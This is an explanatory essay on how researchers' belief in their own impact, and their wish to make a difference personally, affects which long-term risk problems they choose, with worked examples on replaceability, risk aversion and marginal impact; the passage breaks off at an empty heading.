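# How researchers' belief in their own impact shapes what they work on in long-term risk research

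## What it means for a researcher to feel effective

Long-term risk work is research on how to lower the chance of catastrophes that would kill much of humanity or permanently damage its future. Its subjects include nuclear war, pandemics, extreme climate change and the loss of human control over advanced AI. Researchers rarely find out whether their work in this field changed anything, so they rely on felt efficacy when they choose a problem. Felt efficacy is a researcher's belief, right or wrong, that their own work changes outcomes.

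A biologist with three years of funding might have to choose between two problems. She could improve a method for detecting viruses in city wastewater. She has the samples, knows the technique, and would have results within months. Or she could work out how inspectors might check that no state is secretly building biological weapons. The 1972 treaty that bans these weapons has no system for checking, and she suspects that this gap matters more than anything wastewater testing can fix. But she has no data or method, and she doesn't know how she would start. She chooses wastewater because she feels she can make a difference there.

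### Three beliefs inside one feeling

A researcher who says she feels effective might mean that she believes she can do the work. Psychologists call this self-efficacy, a term from Albert Bandura, who in the 1970s distinguished people's confidence that they can carry out an action from their expectation of what the action will bring about. That expectation is now called response efficacy, the belief that the task, once carried out, will reduce the threat. Crosman, Bostrom and Hayes (2019), in *Efficacy foundations for risk communication*, describe the two as how easy an action is and how effective it is.

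She might also mean that the field would achieve less without her. This is participative efficacy, the belief that one's own contribution adds something to what the group would achieve anyway. *Believing in "making a difference" to collective efforts* (van Zomeren, Saguy and Schellhaas, 2013) introduced the idea to explain a paradox. People join a group more readily when they are more confident that it will reach its goal, even though someone who expects the group to succeed without him has little practical reason to join. The proposed explanation is that people also hold beliefs about whether their own share counts, and in three studies those beliefs predicted who took part. The studies were correlational, so it may instead be that taking part leads people to believe that they matter.

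Each belief can exist without the other two. A modeller has only self-efficacy if she knows that she can simulate the spread of a virus through airports, but doubts that any government would act on the result and knows of four other groups with much the same model. A policy scholar has only response efficacy if he is sure that a vaccine against all coronaviruses would cut the risk of a pandemic, but has no training in immunology and knows that the laboratories developing it don't need him. Participative efficacy is harder to isolate, but the only crop scientist on a team that studies food supply after a nuclear war might have it alone. Nobody else would add whatever she manages to add, but she may still doubt that she can get the crop model to run or that anyone in power would read the output.

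Surveys have often run these beliefs together. Crosman and colleagues criticise one item about whether there are simple things a person can do that reduce the harm of the climate crisis. Someone who disagrees could mean that the things aren't simple or that they don't help. Bostrom, Hayes and Crosman (2018) tested whether people keep ease and effect apart in *Efficacy, Action and Support for Reducing Climate Change Risks*. They surveyed two American samples, 405 online workers and 1,820 people from a nationally representative panel. For each of a list of actions, such as halving air travel, they asked how easy it would be for the respondent, the public or the government to do it, and what effect it would have on global warming. Answers grouped more by question than by actor. Across respondents, ratings of effect tended to rise and fall together whoever was to act, and so did ratings of ease,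 though less closely.

The team built four scales from this, measuring the ease and the effect of both personal action and collective or government action. They checked the scales with Cronbach's alpha, a statistic that approaches 1 when the items on a scale correlate strongly. In the larger sample, alpha was 0.92 for the effect of collective or government action and 0.83 for the effect of personal action. For ease, it was 0.76 for collective or government action and 0.59 for personal action.

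A figure of 0.59 is low, probably because being able to fly less has little to do with being able to argue with a sceptical neighbour. Self-efficacy is specific to particular tasks, so the biologist's confidence at the bench is poor evidence of how well she would design inspections. The high figures for response efficacy show that respondents' beliefs were consistent, but consistent beliefs can still carry little information about what works. Respondents who thought one measure would work tended to think others would too, regardless of the scientific evidence, and as a group they did not reliably distinguish useful measures from useless ones such as giving up aerosol cans.

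Beliefs about whether an action is easy and whether it works can also change independently. *Increasing climate efficacy is not a surefire means to promoting climate commitment* (2021) describes an experiment in which 161 people in the UK watched a short video about the threat of climate change. Some then watched a second video about what individuals or groups can do, designed to present the actions as both feasible and effective. These viewers believed more strongly than the control group that the actions work, but no more strongly that they are easy. Both studies asked the public about climate action, and neither measured participative efficacy, so they support the distinction but don't show how these beliefs relate among scientists.

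### What the difference is measured against

Felt efficacy ought to track counterfactual impact, the difference between what happens with a person's work and what would have happened without it. This can be far smaller than what the work itself achieves because of replaceability, the degree to which someone else would have done the same work if this person had not. MacAskill (2013), in *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*, imagines Sophie, a charity worker who saves ten lives a week. If she had turned the job down, the charity would have hired someone slightly less good who would have saved nine. Sophie's counterfactual impact is therefore one life a week, although she sees ten people saved.

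Peter Medawar, a Nobel Prize-winning British immunologist, thought simultaneous discovery "utterly commonplace" because scientists on the same road tend to reach the same destination (quoted in Today in Science History's *Sir Peter B. Medawar Quotes on Scientist*). If he was right, the counterfactual impact of many discoveries is only that they came sooner. That may be worth little in most of science, but a vaccine that arrives a year sooner could be worth a great deal if the pandemic starts in that year.

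The replaceability argument is easy to overstate. 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice, promoted it and then partly retreated in *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015). The article says that someone who fits a job well is probably not especially replaceable, and that anyone who wants to be confident that replaceability makes a job low-impact needs a much more detailed analysis. A researcher can therefore go wrong by crediting Sophie with all ten lives, or by assuming an equally good stand-in who doesn't exist.

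### Where felt efficacy enters a ranking of problems

None of this yet says which problem to choose. A common method, which the grant-maker Coefficient Giving first created, breaks the value of one more person into parts that are easier to estimate. In 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, the parts multiply:

good done per extra person = (good done per share of the problem solved) × (share solved per proportional increase in effort) × (proportional increase in effort per extra person)

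The 80,000 Hours framework scores problems on scale, solvability and neglectedness. Solvability is its version of tractability, the progress that an extra unit of effort produces. 80,000 Hours defines it as the fraction of the remaining problem that people would solve by doubling the direct effort on it. Scores are logarithmic, so two points represent a factor of ten, and users add scores instead of multiplying them. Doubling the effort would solve the whole problem at a solvability score of 8 and 0.01% of it at a score of 0. Users can then add up to four points for personal fit, which is how likely a particular person is to excel.

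Researchers' sense of their own efficacy is least likely to affect how they score a problem's scale. It can have some effect on neglectedness, because 80,000 Hours suggests asking whether someone else would step in, which is close to participative efficacy. It can affect solvability a lot. 80,000 Hours calls solvability typically the hardest of the three to score, since it requires a forecast. For malaria or tuberculosis, researchers can consult a record of what past spending achieved. Where progress needs new techniques, the scores usually come from judgement calls, ideally those of many experts, but a researcher choosing her own next project may have only her own judgement. Assessing personal fit involves self-efficacy directly.

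Suppose the biologist scores her two problems, with invented numbers, once when she feels hopeless about weapons inspection and once when she feels more hopeful.

| | Wastewater testing | Weapons inspection, hopeless | Weapons inspection, hopeful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale | 10 | 14 | 14 |
| Neglectedness | 8 | 10 | 10 |
| Solvability | 6 | 0 | 4 |
| Personal fit | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 28 | 24 | 30 |

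80,000 Hours treats a gap of four points or more as grounds for reasonable confidence and a gap of three or less as a close call. When she feels hopeless, she can be reasonably confident that wastewater is the better choice, but when she feels hopeful, the choice is close and leans towards inspection. Her estimate of the value of working on inspection has moved by six points, a factor of a thousand, although nothing about the weapons has changed. This is partly because she counts one feeling twice. A problem that seems hopeless gets a low score for solvability, and it also fails to motivate her, which lowers her personal fit.

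80,000 Hours' own career advice gives some reason to distrust the feeling. *Personal fit* warns that gut-level motivation doesn't reliably predict success, though it adds that a lack of excitement should give a person pause. *How to find the right career for you* says more bluntly that people can't work out by introspection what they will be good at. The framework also scores a one-in-ten chance of solving a whole problem the same as a certainty of solving a tenth of it, but many people don't feel that the two are equal. Philosophers call this attitude difference-making risk aversion when it concerns one's own effect.

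### The older case for letting it in

Working scientists defended this use of felt efficacy long before anyone put it on a logarithmic scale. "Good scientists study the most important problems they think they can solve," Medawar wrote. He saw research as the art of the soluble. A scientist's job was to solve problems, and nobody admired a scientist for failing at one beyond his competence. *Proper Studies and the Art of the Soluble* (Taylor, 1991) quotes the fuller passage, in which Medawar accepts that some of the most important problems in biology had to wait because they were not yet on the agenda of practical research.

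Richard Hamming, a mathematician at Bell Labs, went further in his 1986 talk *You and Your Research*. He held that a problem is important only if one has a reasonable attack on it, meaning a way to begin that has a fair chance of making progress. His examples were time travel, teleportation and antigravity. Any of them would have enormous consequences, but he thought he and his colleagues had been right to ignore them because they had no attack. Hamming's rule would require the biologist to say that inspection isn't yet an important problem, whereas Medawar's would let her say that it matters more and that she is leaving it for later.

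This is sensible, because a scientist usually knows more about whether she has a way to approach a problem than about what her results will eventually do for the world, and spending a career on an insoluble problem helps nobody. But people often find an attack by looking for one. 80,000 Hours argues that a problem nobody has worked on could easily turn out to be more solvable than people think, and that finding this out is valuable in itself. If everyone in a field waits for a reasonable attack, the field may never produce one. Some critics of AI alignment research see a related failure there, the streetlight effect, in which people work where progress is easy to see instead of where the problem lies.

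Medawar's rule also depends on what scientists *think* they can solve, yet he warned elsewhere that how strongly a scientist believes a hypothesis has no bearing on whether it is true. He had learned this by twice spending two years looking for evidence for hypotheses he loved before finding that they were groundless. His rule works tolerably well in laboratory science because a scientist who is wrong about what she can solve will usually find out within a few years.

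### Why long-term risk is a hard case

Someone who works on long-term risk may never find out whether their work was effective. The philosopher Nick Bostrom observes in *Existential Risks* that people learned to manage older dangers, from poisonous foods to epidemics, by trial and error. That method does not work for the worst outcomes, which can happen only once, and extinction would leave nobody to learn from it.

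Success is nearly as uninformative, because its only visible result is that no catastrophe occurs. Suppose a catastrophe has a one-in-a-thousand chance of occurring each year, and a research field may have cut that chance in half. Over a forty-year career, the probability of seeing no catastrophe is about 96% if the field achieved nothing and about 98% if it succeeded. A researcher who started with even odds that the field had succeeded should, after forty years without a catastrophe, raise her estimate only to 50.5%. If the yearly risk had been one in a hundred, she would reach only 55%. These estimates are for the whole field, and her own contribution would be far harder to detect.

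So she relies on proxies, such as accepted papers, renewed grants and invitations to speak. These are real evidence, but mostly of self-efficacy, because they show that she can do work her peers respect. They are much weaker evidence of response efficacy. Even if her wastewater method reliably finds known viruses, she still has to assume that it would find an unknown one early enough to matter, and that officials would act on the warning. The proxies provide almost no evidence of participative efficacy, because a journal publishes a good paper whether or not another group was about to submit the same result. Outside evaluators face the same difficulty. A commenter in the forum discussion *Why isn't there a charity evaluator for longtermist projects* names the lack of feedback loops as a core challenge for anyone trying to judge such work.

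When researchers get little feedback on their work, worry may be one of the things that shape their belief in their own impact. *Evidence for motivated control* (2025) finds that people who are more distressed about climate change also hold stronger efficacy beliefs, and discusses the possibility that distress motivates them to believe they can help. If that carries over to researchers, those most frightened by a risk would tend to feel most effective against it, regardless of what their work achieved. The experimental evidence is narrower. In a study by Hornsey and colleagues, people who received high-threat climate messages came to believe more strongly in what people can achieve together, but their belief in what they could achieve as individuals did not differ from that of people who received low-threat messages.

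## Wanting to make a difference and wanting a better outcome

The biologist who picks wastewater testing because she can make a difference there would probably say she is trying to do good, and usually she would be right. But wanting to make a difference means wanting to play a part in the outcome herself, which is different from wanting fewer deaths, whoever prevents them. Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues (2022) argue in *On the desire to make a difference* that these two wishes can favor different choices, and that people who mean to help can then choose what is worse for the world by their own standards. They later published the argument in *Philosophical Studies* (Greaves et al., 2024).

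The philosophers compare preferences with those of a purely benevolent person, who prefers one option to another if and only if it is better, no matter who brings it about. They don't assume that benevolence is all that matters morally, so they don't call the desire to make a difference wrong. They claim that some forms of it can't be benevolence, which should bother anyone who has the desire and thinks it is benevolent.

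### Who does the good

Abdullah and Jacinta each pass a pond where a child is drowning, and there is room for only one rescuer. Abdullah is better placed to do it, but Jacinta is keen to be the one who does good, so she jumps in first. She pulls the child out, so she makes a big difference in the sense that Greaves and colleagues call direct causal impact. In their outcome-comparison sense, the difference she makes is how much better things go if she acts than if she does nothing. By that measure she has done no good and perhaps some harm, since Abdullah would have carried out the rescue better.

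The outcome-comparison sense is close to counterfactual impact, and people who plan careers around doing good mostly accept that it is the one that matters. In a talk on the paper, Greaves imagines an animal lover who wants to work in a shelter but could take a job in a bank and donate enough to hire three shelter workers. If she cares about the animals, the bank may be the better choice, even though she wouldn't work with them herself. A researcher repeats Jacinta's mistake when she rushes to work on a problem that a better-equipped group was about to take on.

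Even someone who counts only outcome-comparison differences can end up hoping for a worse outcome. Suppose Jon hears of a landslide in a neighbouring town and can join the rescue with almost no sacrifice. If the landslide is severe, 20 people will die without his help and 14 with it. If it is mild, 3 will die without his help and 1 with it. He would save six people in the severe case and two in the mild one. So if he always prefers the world where he makes the bigger difference, he has to hope for the severe landslide, even though 13 more people would die. Nobody would hope for a disease that takes twenty years off their life over one that takes three just because they could win back six years instead of two.

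Greaves and colleagues don't rely much on this case, because Jon can't act on his wish. If he could make the landslide worse, the extra deaths would count against him as part of the difference he made. A similar wish may have more effect in research. Researchers don't control how likely a pandemic is, but they influence how likely other people think it is, and a researcher whose career matters more if the risk is large has a motive to conclude that it is large.

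In *A theory of impact philanthropy*, Duncan (2004) models people like Jon as "impact philanthropists", donors who want to make a difference personally. Other donors' gifts can reduce an impact philanthropist's satisfaction by leaving less for him to do. Greaves and colleagues quote Duncan's remark that "an impact philanthropist cannot enjoy saving children if the children save themselves." In Duncan's model, total giving may fall as a result, and donors come into conflict with charities because they want to target their gifts. A risk researcher with the same motive would be a little disappointed if another group solved her problem. Hungerman and Ottoni-Wilhelm (2021), in *Impure Impact Giving*, later modelled donors who value money from their own pockets differently from the matching money that their gifts bring in.

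### Averse to risk in what?

When outcomes are uncertain, wanting to make a difference can change what people do. Greaves and colleagues describe Mustafa, who is choosing whether to give $1,000 to a charity that distributes malaria bednets or one that treats children for parasitic worms. He thinks bednets do slightly more good on average, but he gives each charity a 50% chance of doing no net good in the long run. Splitting the money might reduce his chance of achieving nothing from 50% to 25%. Evie, who also has $1,000, accepts that reducing the risk of human extinction does the most good in expectation. But the chance that her money prevents extinction may be one in a trillion trillion, whereas a health charity would be much more likely to do a modest amount of good.

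Mustafa would maximise expected value by funding only bednets, and Evie by funding work on extinction risk. Greaves and colleagues report that many people in such positions would rather split the money or fund health, and say the alternative is too risky. The philosophers acknowledge that their evidence is anecdotal, and they offer no survey or experiment to show how common the preference is.

A risk-averse person dislikes a wider spread of results around the same average. For example, she prefers $100 for sure to an even chance of $50 or $150. In this setting, ordinary risk aversion applies to how good the world turns out to be. Difference-making risk aversion applies to the size of the difference a person makes herself, so someone who has it prefers a surer personal difference to a less certain one of equal, and sometimes greater, expected size.

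An example with invented numbers shows how much these attitudes can differ. Suppose the world is worth 1,000 units if it avoids a catastrophe and nothing if it doesn't, and the chance of catastrophe is 10%. A researcher can choose a sure project, which adds 1 unit whatever happens, or a prevention project, which cuts the chance of catastrophe to 9%. A common way to model risk aversion is to take the square root of each possible result before averaging, so that each extra unit counts for less than the one before.

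| | Sure project | Prevention project |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value of the world | 901 | 910 |
| Average square root of her own difference | 1 | 0.32 |
| Average square root of the world's value | 28.57 | 28.78 |

Suppose a researcher must choose between a project that is sure to do some good and one that has a 1% chance of preventing a catastrophe. If she is averse to risk in how much difference she makes, she takes the sure project, because the prevention project has a 99% chance of changing nothing. If she is instead equally averse to risk in how the world turns out, she takes the prevention project, because it helps only when the world would otherwise be at its worst. One person's real chance of averting a catastrophe is usually far below 1%, which makes prevention even less appealing to a researcher who wants to be sure of making a difference.

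Ordinary risk aversion doesn't always favour preventing extinction. If humanity survives, its future might be worse than no future, and a cautious person gives extra weight to that possibility. In *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, Richard Pettigrew argues that risk-averse reasoning can even recommend hastening extinction, but he takes no position on what to conclude from this. In a reply, Mogensen (2024) connects the argument to Lara Buchak's view that people who choose on behalf of others should be cautious by default. In *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, Kowalczyk and Venkatesh hold that nobody should work to hasten extinction, even if considerable risk aversion is warranted.

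Buchak also gives a different account of people like Mustafa. *How should risk and ambiguity affect our charitable giving* argues that avoiding risk can be a good reason to divide donations between charities. Greaves and colleagues think this reasoning requires an aversion to risk in the difference one makes oneself. On Buchak's account, some of the behaviour they find suspect may have a more respectable explanation.

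For extinction risk, the effect of risk aversion also depends heavily on what counts as making a difference. *How can risk aversion affect your cause prioritization*, by Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that compares ways of doing good, presents three models of difference-making risk aversion. In two of them, work makes a difference only if it averts a catastrophe that would otherwise have happened. If lowering the probability counted too, the researcher in the example would be certain to make a difference, and her aversion would give her no reason to avoid prevention. She would still have to believe that her work lowers the probability, and she gets little feedback on whether it does.

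### A coin toss that goes wrong

Greaves and colleagues give two arguments that difference-making risk aversion can't be benevolent. One uses a fair coin. The table shows how good the world will be under each option, followed by the difference the agent makes compared with doing nothing.

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| World if she does nothing | 10 | 0 |
| World if she chooses A | 20 | 10 |
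| World if she chooses B | 10 | 20 + x |
| Difference made by A | 10 | 10 |
| Difference made by B | 0 | 20 + x |

For the world, A gives an even chance of 10 or 20, and B gives an even chance of 10 or 20 + x, where x is positive. B is plainly better, because it makes the good result slightly better and otherwise only moves it from heads to tails, which shouldn't matter to anyone. But for an agent who looks at the difference she makes, A gives a certain 10, while B gives an even chance of 0 or 20 + x. If she dislikes risk in that difference and x is small enough, she chooses A.

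With square roots, A scores √10 and B scores ½√(20 + x). She prefers A when √10 > ½√(20 + x), which simplifies to x < 20. A footnote in the working paper puts the limit at 2.5, which makes the problem look much smaller than it is. At x = 19, she still prefers A, even though it leaves the world with 15 units on average and B leaves it with 24.5.

She violates stochastic dominance. B stochastically dominates A if, for every level of goodness, B is at least as likely as A to reach it, and for some level B is more likely. Both options are certain to reach 10 and have a 50% chance of reaching 20, but only B can reach 20 + x. Stochastic dominance is a weak requirement for a benevolent person. Christian Tarsney points out in *Exceeding Expectations* (2018) that when nothing else is uncertain, it doesn't require anyone to prefer a 50% chance of saving 1,000 lives to a 51% chance of saving 10. It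 allows a great deal of caution, but difference-making risk aversion still violates it.

How often it does so outside the example is less clear. The example works because the world is already better under heads, where B does nothing. B dominates A only if doing nothing leaves the world between 10 and 10 + x units better under heads than under tails. In the catastrophe example, prevention doesn't dominate the sure project, because only the sure project gives any chance of a world worth 1,001 units. A researcher who prefers the sure project therefore hasn't violated stochastic dominance in that example. But she may violate it if she is unsure enough about how much value there is in the rest of the world. Tarsney argues that this uncertainty makes options with higher expected value dominate in many more cases.

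Economists have found a related mistake in choices about money. In *Narrow Bracketing and Dominated Choices*, Rabin and Weizsäcker studied people who judge each gamble separately instead of looking at their total winnings. They proved that most kinds of risk preference can lead such people to choose a dominated combination of gambles, and people often did so in their laboratory experiment with real stakes. *Decision Making Under Multidimensional Risk* (2026) proves that dominance is easier to satisfy when people consider more of their income together. A researcher who considers only her own contribution is doing something similar to judging each gamble separately. But nobody in these studies was trying to help anyone, so the studies support the anecdote only indirectly.

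### When everyone plays safe

The other argument concerns groups. Rio and Renzo can each choose Safe, which saves two lives for certain but also does harm equivalent to losing x lives, or Risky, which saves either four lives or none, with equal probability. If both choose Risky, exactly one will succeed, though neither knows which, so together they save four lives for certain. If both choose Safe, they save the net equivalent of 4 − 2x lives.

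Each person considers only the difference he makes himself, so he compares a certain 2 − x with a coin toss between 0 and 4. If x is small enough, anyone with difference-making risk aversion chooses Safe. When both do, the overall result is worse than if both had chosen Risky, however the coin lands. For example, if each values his difference by its square root, Safe scores √(2 − x) and Risky scores an average of 1, so both choose Safe until x reaches 1. Just below that point, they together save the equivalent of about two lives when they could have saved four.

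Benevolent people can also fail together. Two friends who want to have lunch together may go to different restaurants because each guessed wrongly about the other. To rule out bad guesses and disagreements about the facts, Greaves and colleagues define strong collective defeat as a situation in which people assign the same probabilities to events, yet every stable combination of their choices is certain to turn out worse than some other combination open to them. A combination is stable if nobody would want to change their own choice, given what the others do. If everyone wants to maximise the same expected value, strong collective defeat can't happen, because the combination with the highest expected value is itself stable. Rio and Renzo's failure isn't due to false beliefs, so it must come from what they want.

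Greaves and colleagues think this argument is sound but not conclusive, because two people who care only about the state of the world can also undermine each other if one is more risk averse. They reply that those two could fix the problem by agreeing on how cautious to be, whereas Rio and Renzo would have to care less about their own shares.

The same thing could happen across a whole research field. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that ten researchers face a problem with ten possible solutions, exactly one of which will work, and that solving it is worth 100 units. Each researcher can either try a different solution or do other useful work that is certain to be worth 5 units. If they all try a solution, the field is certain to gain 100 units. If they all choose the safe work, it gains 50. But by the square-root measure, each researcher values the safe work at 2.2 and the attempt at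 1, so all ten choose the safe work. They would still choose it if it were worth only 2 units each, and the field would then gain 20.

Real research bets aren't arranged so neatly. If the ten work on separate problems, each worth 100 units and each with an independent 10% chance of success, there is a 35% chance that they all fail. Someone with the same square-root aversion to risk in the field's total would still want them all to make the attempt, because the expected square root of the total is 7.9 if they do and 7.1 if they all play safe. If every attempt depends on one shared assumption, for example that governments will listen, they all succeed or fail together. The expected square root for making the attempts is then only 3.2, so the same person would want them all to play safe. A field therefore has good reason to be cautious when its bets depend on the same assumption, but a researcher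 who thinks only about her own chance of failure won't notice whether they do.

Many people who work on long-term risk would say that they don't know their chance of success, which is different from knowing that it is low. Preferring known odds to unknown ones is called ambiguity aversion, and Greaves and colleagues show that it causes similar problems when people apply it to the difference they make themselves. In their example, two people bet on the colour of a ball, one on black and one on red. Each can use an urn with equal numbers of black and red balls, where a win saves 10 lives, or one with unknown proportions, where a win does slightly more good. If both use the unknown urn, one of them is bound to win, so the extra good is certain, but they lose it if both avoid the unknown odds. Ambiguity aversion of this kind needn't violate stochastic dominance, but it does lead to collective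 defeat.

### Can the preference be defended?

Greaves and colleagues suspect that people who want to make a difference themselves want their lives to mean something. A donor who buys bednets may save children who would otherwise have died. Someone who gives up a comfortable career to work on extinction risk will most probably change nothing, and may feel that the sacrifice was for nothing. Greaves and colleagues find this desire for meaning easy to understand but doubt that it is coherent, because someone who hopes to find meaning in being benevolent can't find it by acting against benevolence.

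That answer works only against people who seek meaning through benevolence. A scientist who says openly that she wants a career she can look back on with satisfaction isn't confused, and wanting this may help her work better. But it doesn't help her judge which problem matters most.

One of the researchers behind the Rethink Priorities models has defended difference-making risk aversion as a local strategy. People usually know much more about what their own action will change than about how good the world will be overall, so they might do the most good by focusing on their own contribution, much as children may do best if parents each look after their own. The researcher concedes that this strategy probably doesn't always work and perhaps doesn't work very often. It also seems weakest for long-term risk. A malaria charity can count nets and deaths, so its donors have a fair idea of the difference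 they make. A researcher on engineered pandemics often knows more about the overall danger than about her own effect on it, so ignoring the overall danger would mean ignoring her better information.

The same defender doubts that the preference is really about oneself. People also object when a philanthropist moves money from helping malnourished children to helping insects that are probably not sentient, though this doesn't make the objectors' own lives less meaningful. Perhaps they care that humanity as a whole makes a difference. This answers the charge of vanity well, but it gives an individual researcher little reason to avoid risky projects. Greaves and colleagues note that people escape strong collective defeat if they are averse to risk in the difference they make together, and they question why the group shouldn't include everyone. A field that thought this way would accept many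 projects that were each unlikely to succeed, provided that they didn't all fail together.

St Jules (2024), in *Better difference-making views*, sympathises with the wish to make a difference but rejects the standard version of it, partly because it treats doing nothing as a special baseline. Most projects might backfire, so someone who weighs the harm she might do more heavily than the good may end up doing nothing. If she measures her impact against her current plan instead, she will tend to stick with that plan, which looks like status quo bias. A biologist who already works on wastewater would then need an unusually strong reason to switch.

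One of several repairs St Jules proposes is to give less than proportional weight to large harms as well as large benefits. This makes paralysis less likely but doesn't help with the coin. With the arctangent, the S-shaped function St Jules uses as an example, the agent chooses A over B no matter how large x is, and Rio and Renzo still both choose Safe when x is small.

Another repair is to order each option's outcomes from worst to best before comparing the options. Doing nothing then gives 0 and 10, A gives 10 and 20, and B gives 10 and 20 + x. The differences are 10 and 10 for A, and 10 and 10 + x for B, so the agent chooses B and respects stochastic dominance. St Jules admits that this loses some of the appeal of difference-making, because the agent no longer compares what happens with what would have happened in the same circumstances. It also doesn't solve the problem for Rio and Renzo,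 because whatever Renzo does, Rio still sees 2 − x for sure from Safe and an even chance of 0 or 4 from Risky.

St Jules also suggests comparing every option with every other, rather than treating doing nothing as the baseline. Compared with a one-in-a-million chance of saving a million lives, saving one life for certain carries a tiny risk of saving almost a million fewer lives. A person averse to that risk may choose the long shot, even though someone indifferent to risk would value both options equally. This approach may avoid Rio and Renzo's mistake, but it no longer favours the sure contribution that people wanted to defend.

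The objection from stochastic dominance can therefore be answered, but only by giving up part of the original idea, and the objection may not apply to many real choices between research projects. Collective defeat is harder to avoid. The revisions that preserve a researcher's preference for a sure contribution of her own still allow collective defeat in her field. To avoid it, she must either care about what the field achieves together or give up that preference.

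## Calculating one researcher's expected effect

To weigh a sure contribution against a long shot, a researcher needs to estimate the long shot's chance of success. People usually start with how much a whole field reduces a risk. They then estimate how much of that reduction depends on one more researcher, and subtract what someone else would have done in her place. Nobody can measure any of these quantities directly, so a researcher's belief in her own impact can strongly influence her estimate.

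### The next person in the field

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 researchers together cut the chance of a catastrophe by 1 percentage point. The average effect is then a reduction of 10 in a million per researcher. But someone deciding whether to join the field needs to know her marginal effect, which is how much she would add to the total reduction. The two are the same only if the thousandth researcher adds as much as the tenth did.

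She probably adds less, because earlier arrivals tend to take the problems where progress is easiest. One way to model this is to let the total benefit grow with the logarithm of the field's size, so that each doubling of the field adds the same amount. If the benefit starts from a base of 10 people, the cut in risk from n researchers is

cut(n) = k × ln(n ÷ 10)

For 1,000 researchers to achieve 1 percentage point, k must be about 0.0022. The next researcher then adds roughly k ÷ 1,000, or 2.2 in a million, if she makes the field one person larger. If she instead takes a post from someone 80% as good as her, who then leaves the field, the field gains only 20% of that.

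| What the estimate assumes | Cut in risk, per million |
|---|---|
| She gets an equal share of the field's total | 10 |
| She is one more researcher in a field of 1,000 | 2.2 |
| She displaces someone 80% as good, who leaves | 0.4 |

Even 0.4 in a million is a lot by ordinary standards. If the catastrophe would kill all eight billion people alive, it is worth more than 3,000 lives in expectation. 80,000 Hours' *Can one person make a difference?* estimates that the average British doctor saves about three lives over a career. But every figure in the table is a fraction of the 1 percentage point, and nobody has shown that any field has achieved that. If the true figure were a hundredth of a point, every figure in the table would be a hundred times smaller.

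The estimate for doctors uses the same two corrections with better data. Greg Lewis, a doctor who worked on the estimate with 80,000 Hours, compared countries and found that ill health falls steeply as the number of doctors rises, but hardly changes beyond about 150 doctors per 100,000 people. The UK is well past that point, with about 320. A new medical student there also mostly takes the place of another applicant. Lewis later left clinical medicine and went to work on preventing pandemics. Nobody can draw a similar curve for that field, because there is only one world to observe, with one number of pandemic researchers at a time. The logarithm in the example is therefore an assumption. If the benefit grew with the square root of the field's size instead, the next researcher would add 5 in a million.

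How effective a researcher feels also affects these choices. One who has watched her field succeed, and feels that she was part of it, will find it natural to use the average share. One who is sure of her talent may guess that her stand-in, whom she will probably never meet, would be 50% as good as her instead of 80%, which raises her estimate from 0.4 to 1.1 in a million.

Some benefits don't grow smoothly, and Côté and Steuwer (2022) object in *Better vaguely right than precisely wrong in effective altruism* that charity evaluators often assume they do. The benefit of an inspection scheme for biological weapons might come all at once, since states either adopt it or don't. Suppose the scheme would cut the risk by 1 point once enough researchers had worked on it, and that "enough" is equally likely to be any number from 1 to 1,000. Before anyone knew the number, each of the first 1,000 researchers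 would have a one-in-a-thousand chance of being the person who completes the group, so her expected effect would still equal the average share. But if the scheme needed 5,000 people, the 1,001st would achieve nothing unless 3,999 more followed her.

### How many people are there?

The figure of 1,000 is realistic. 80,000 Hours' *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)* estimates that probably around 1,000 people work on AI alignment and control, and that many other risks have tens of people each. If one of those smaller fields had 30 people and followed the same curve, the next person would add about 72 in a million, or 33 times as much as in the larger field. The advice to work on neglected problems rests on this arithmetic, which assumes that the smaller problem is just as tractable.

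Mint's *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?* gives a different kind of count, an estimate by the business intelligence firm Glass.ai. The firm searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites and other public sources, and identified 373 full-time safety staff among more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. The first three companies called the estimate too low but declined to give their own figures.

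In the spring of 2026, a contractor spent several weeks trying to map every AI safety organisation. *AI Safety Ecosystem Research notes* (2026) describes some of the difficulties. Adding up the organisations' headcounts would count some people more than once, because they held positions at several organisations, and would leave out the contractor, who wasn't in any of the headcounts. One programme for young researchers spent perhaps 10–25% of its effort on AI and the rest on subjects such as climate and global health.

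Academics are also easy to miss. *Whose Safety?* (2026) found 34 AI safety papers accepted at a set of research venues in 2020, and 1,282 in 2025. Many of their authors probably work in ordinary university departments and wouldn't be on a list of safety organisations. If the field in the example really had 3,000 people and had achieved only 1 percentage point, the next researcher would add about 0.6 in a million instead of 2.2.

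Growth like this also makes old impressions misleading. On the logarithmic curve, someone who joined when the field had 100 people added ten times as much as someone who joins when it has 1,000. A senior researcher may accurately remember how much one person could do in the early years and still give a student bad advice.

### Guessing how long the world would have waited

For a discovery, the usual question is how much sooner it came because of one person. David Nalin, an American physiologist, showed that cholera patients could simply drink a solution of glucose and salt instead of getting it through a drip or a feeding tube. Researchers estimate that this treatment, oral rehydration therapy, has saved over 50 million lives. 80,000 Hours assumes that someone else would have discovered it eventually, and calculates what Nalin added by multiplying the lives saved per year by the delay he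 prevented:

1.25 million lives a year × 5/12 of a year = about 520,000 lives

The figure of 1.25 million lives a year comes from dividing 50 million lives by 40 years. It is rough, but it is based on records of how many children die of diarrhoea. The five months is "just a guess", according to the career guide. If Nalin brought the treatment forward by one month, he saved about 100,000 lives, and if by five years, over six million. The result depends heavily on this guess, and 80,000 Hours warns that the total could easily be wrong by a factor of ten.

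The method also assumes that making a discovery earlier brings everything after it forward by the same amount. 80,000 Hours doubts this in the case of Karl Landsteiner, who discovered blood groups. It credits him with speeding up safe transfusions by two years and counts 10 million lives saved for each year, but points out that most of the lives were saved much later, once many more people had medical care. Someone else might have discovered blood groups by then, in which case the two years would have made little difference.

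For long-term risk, the yearly chance of a catastrophe matters too. If a severe pandemic has a 1% chance of starting in any given year, a vaccine that comes five months sooner has about a 0.4% chance of being ready for a pandemic it would otherwise have missed. The researcher has to guess both the yearly risk and how much later the vaccine would come without her. The second guess is more personal, because she has to judge how far behind her everyone else is. Studies of fields that suddenly lost a scientist give some evidence on this, but few researchers consult them before choosing a project.

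### When everyone was necessary

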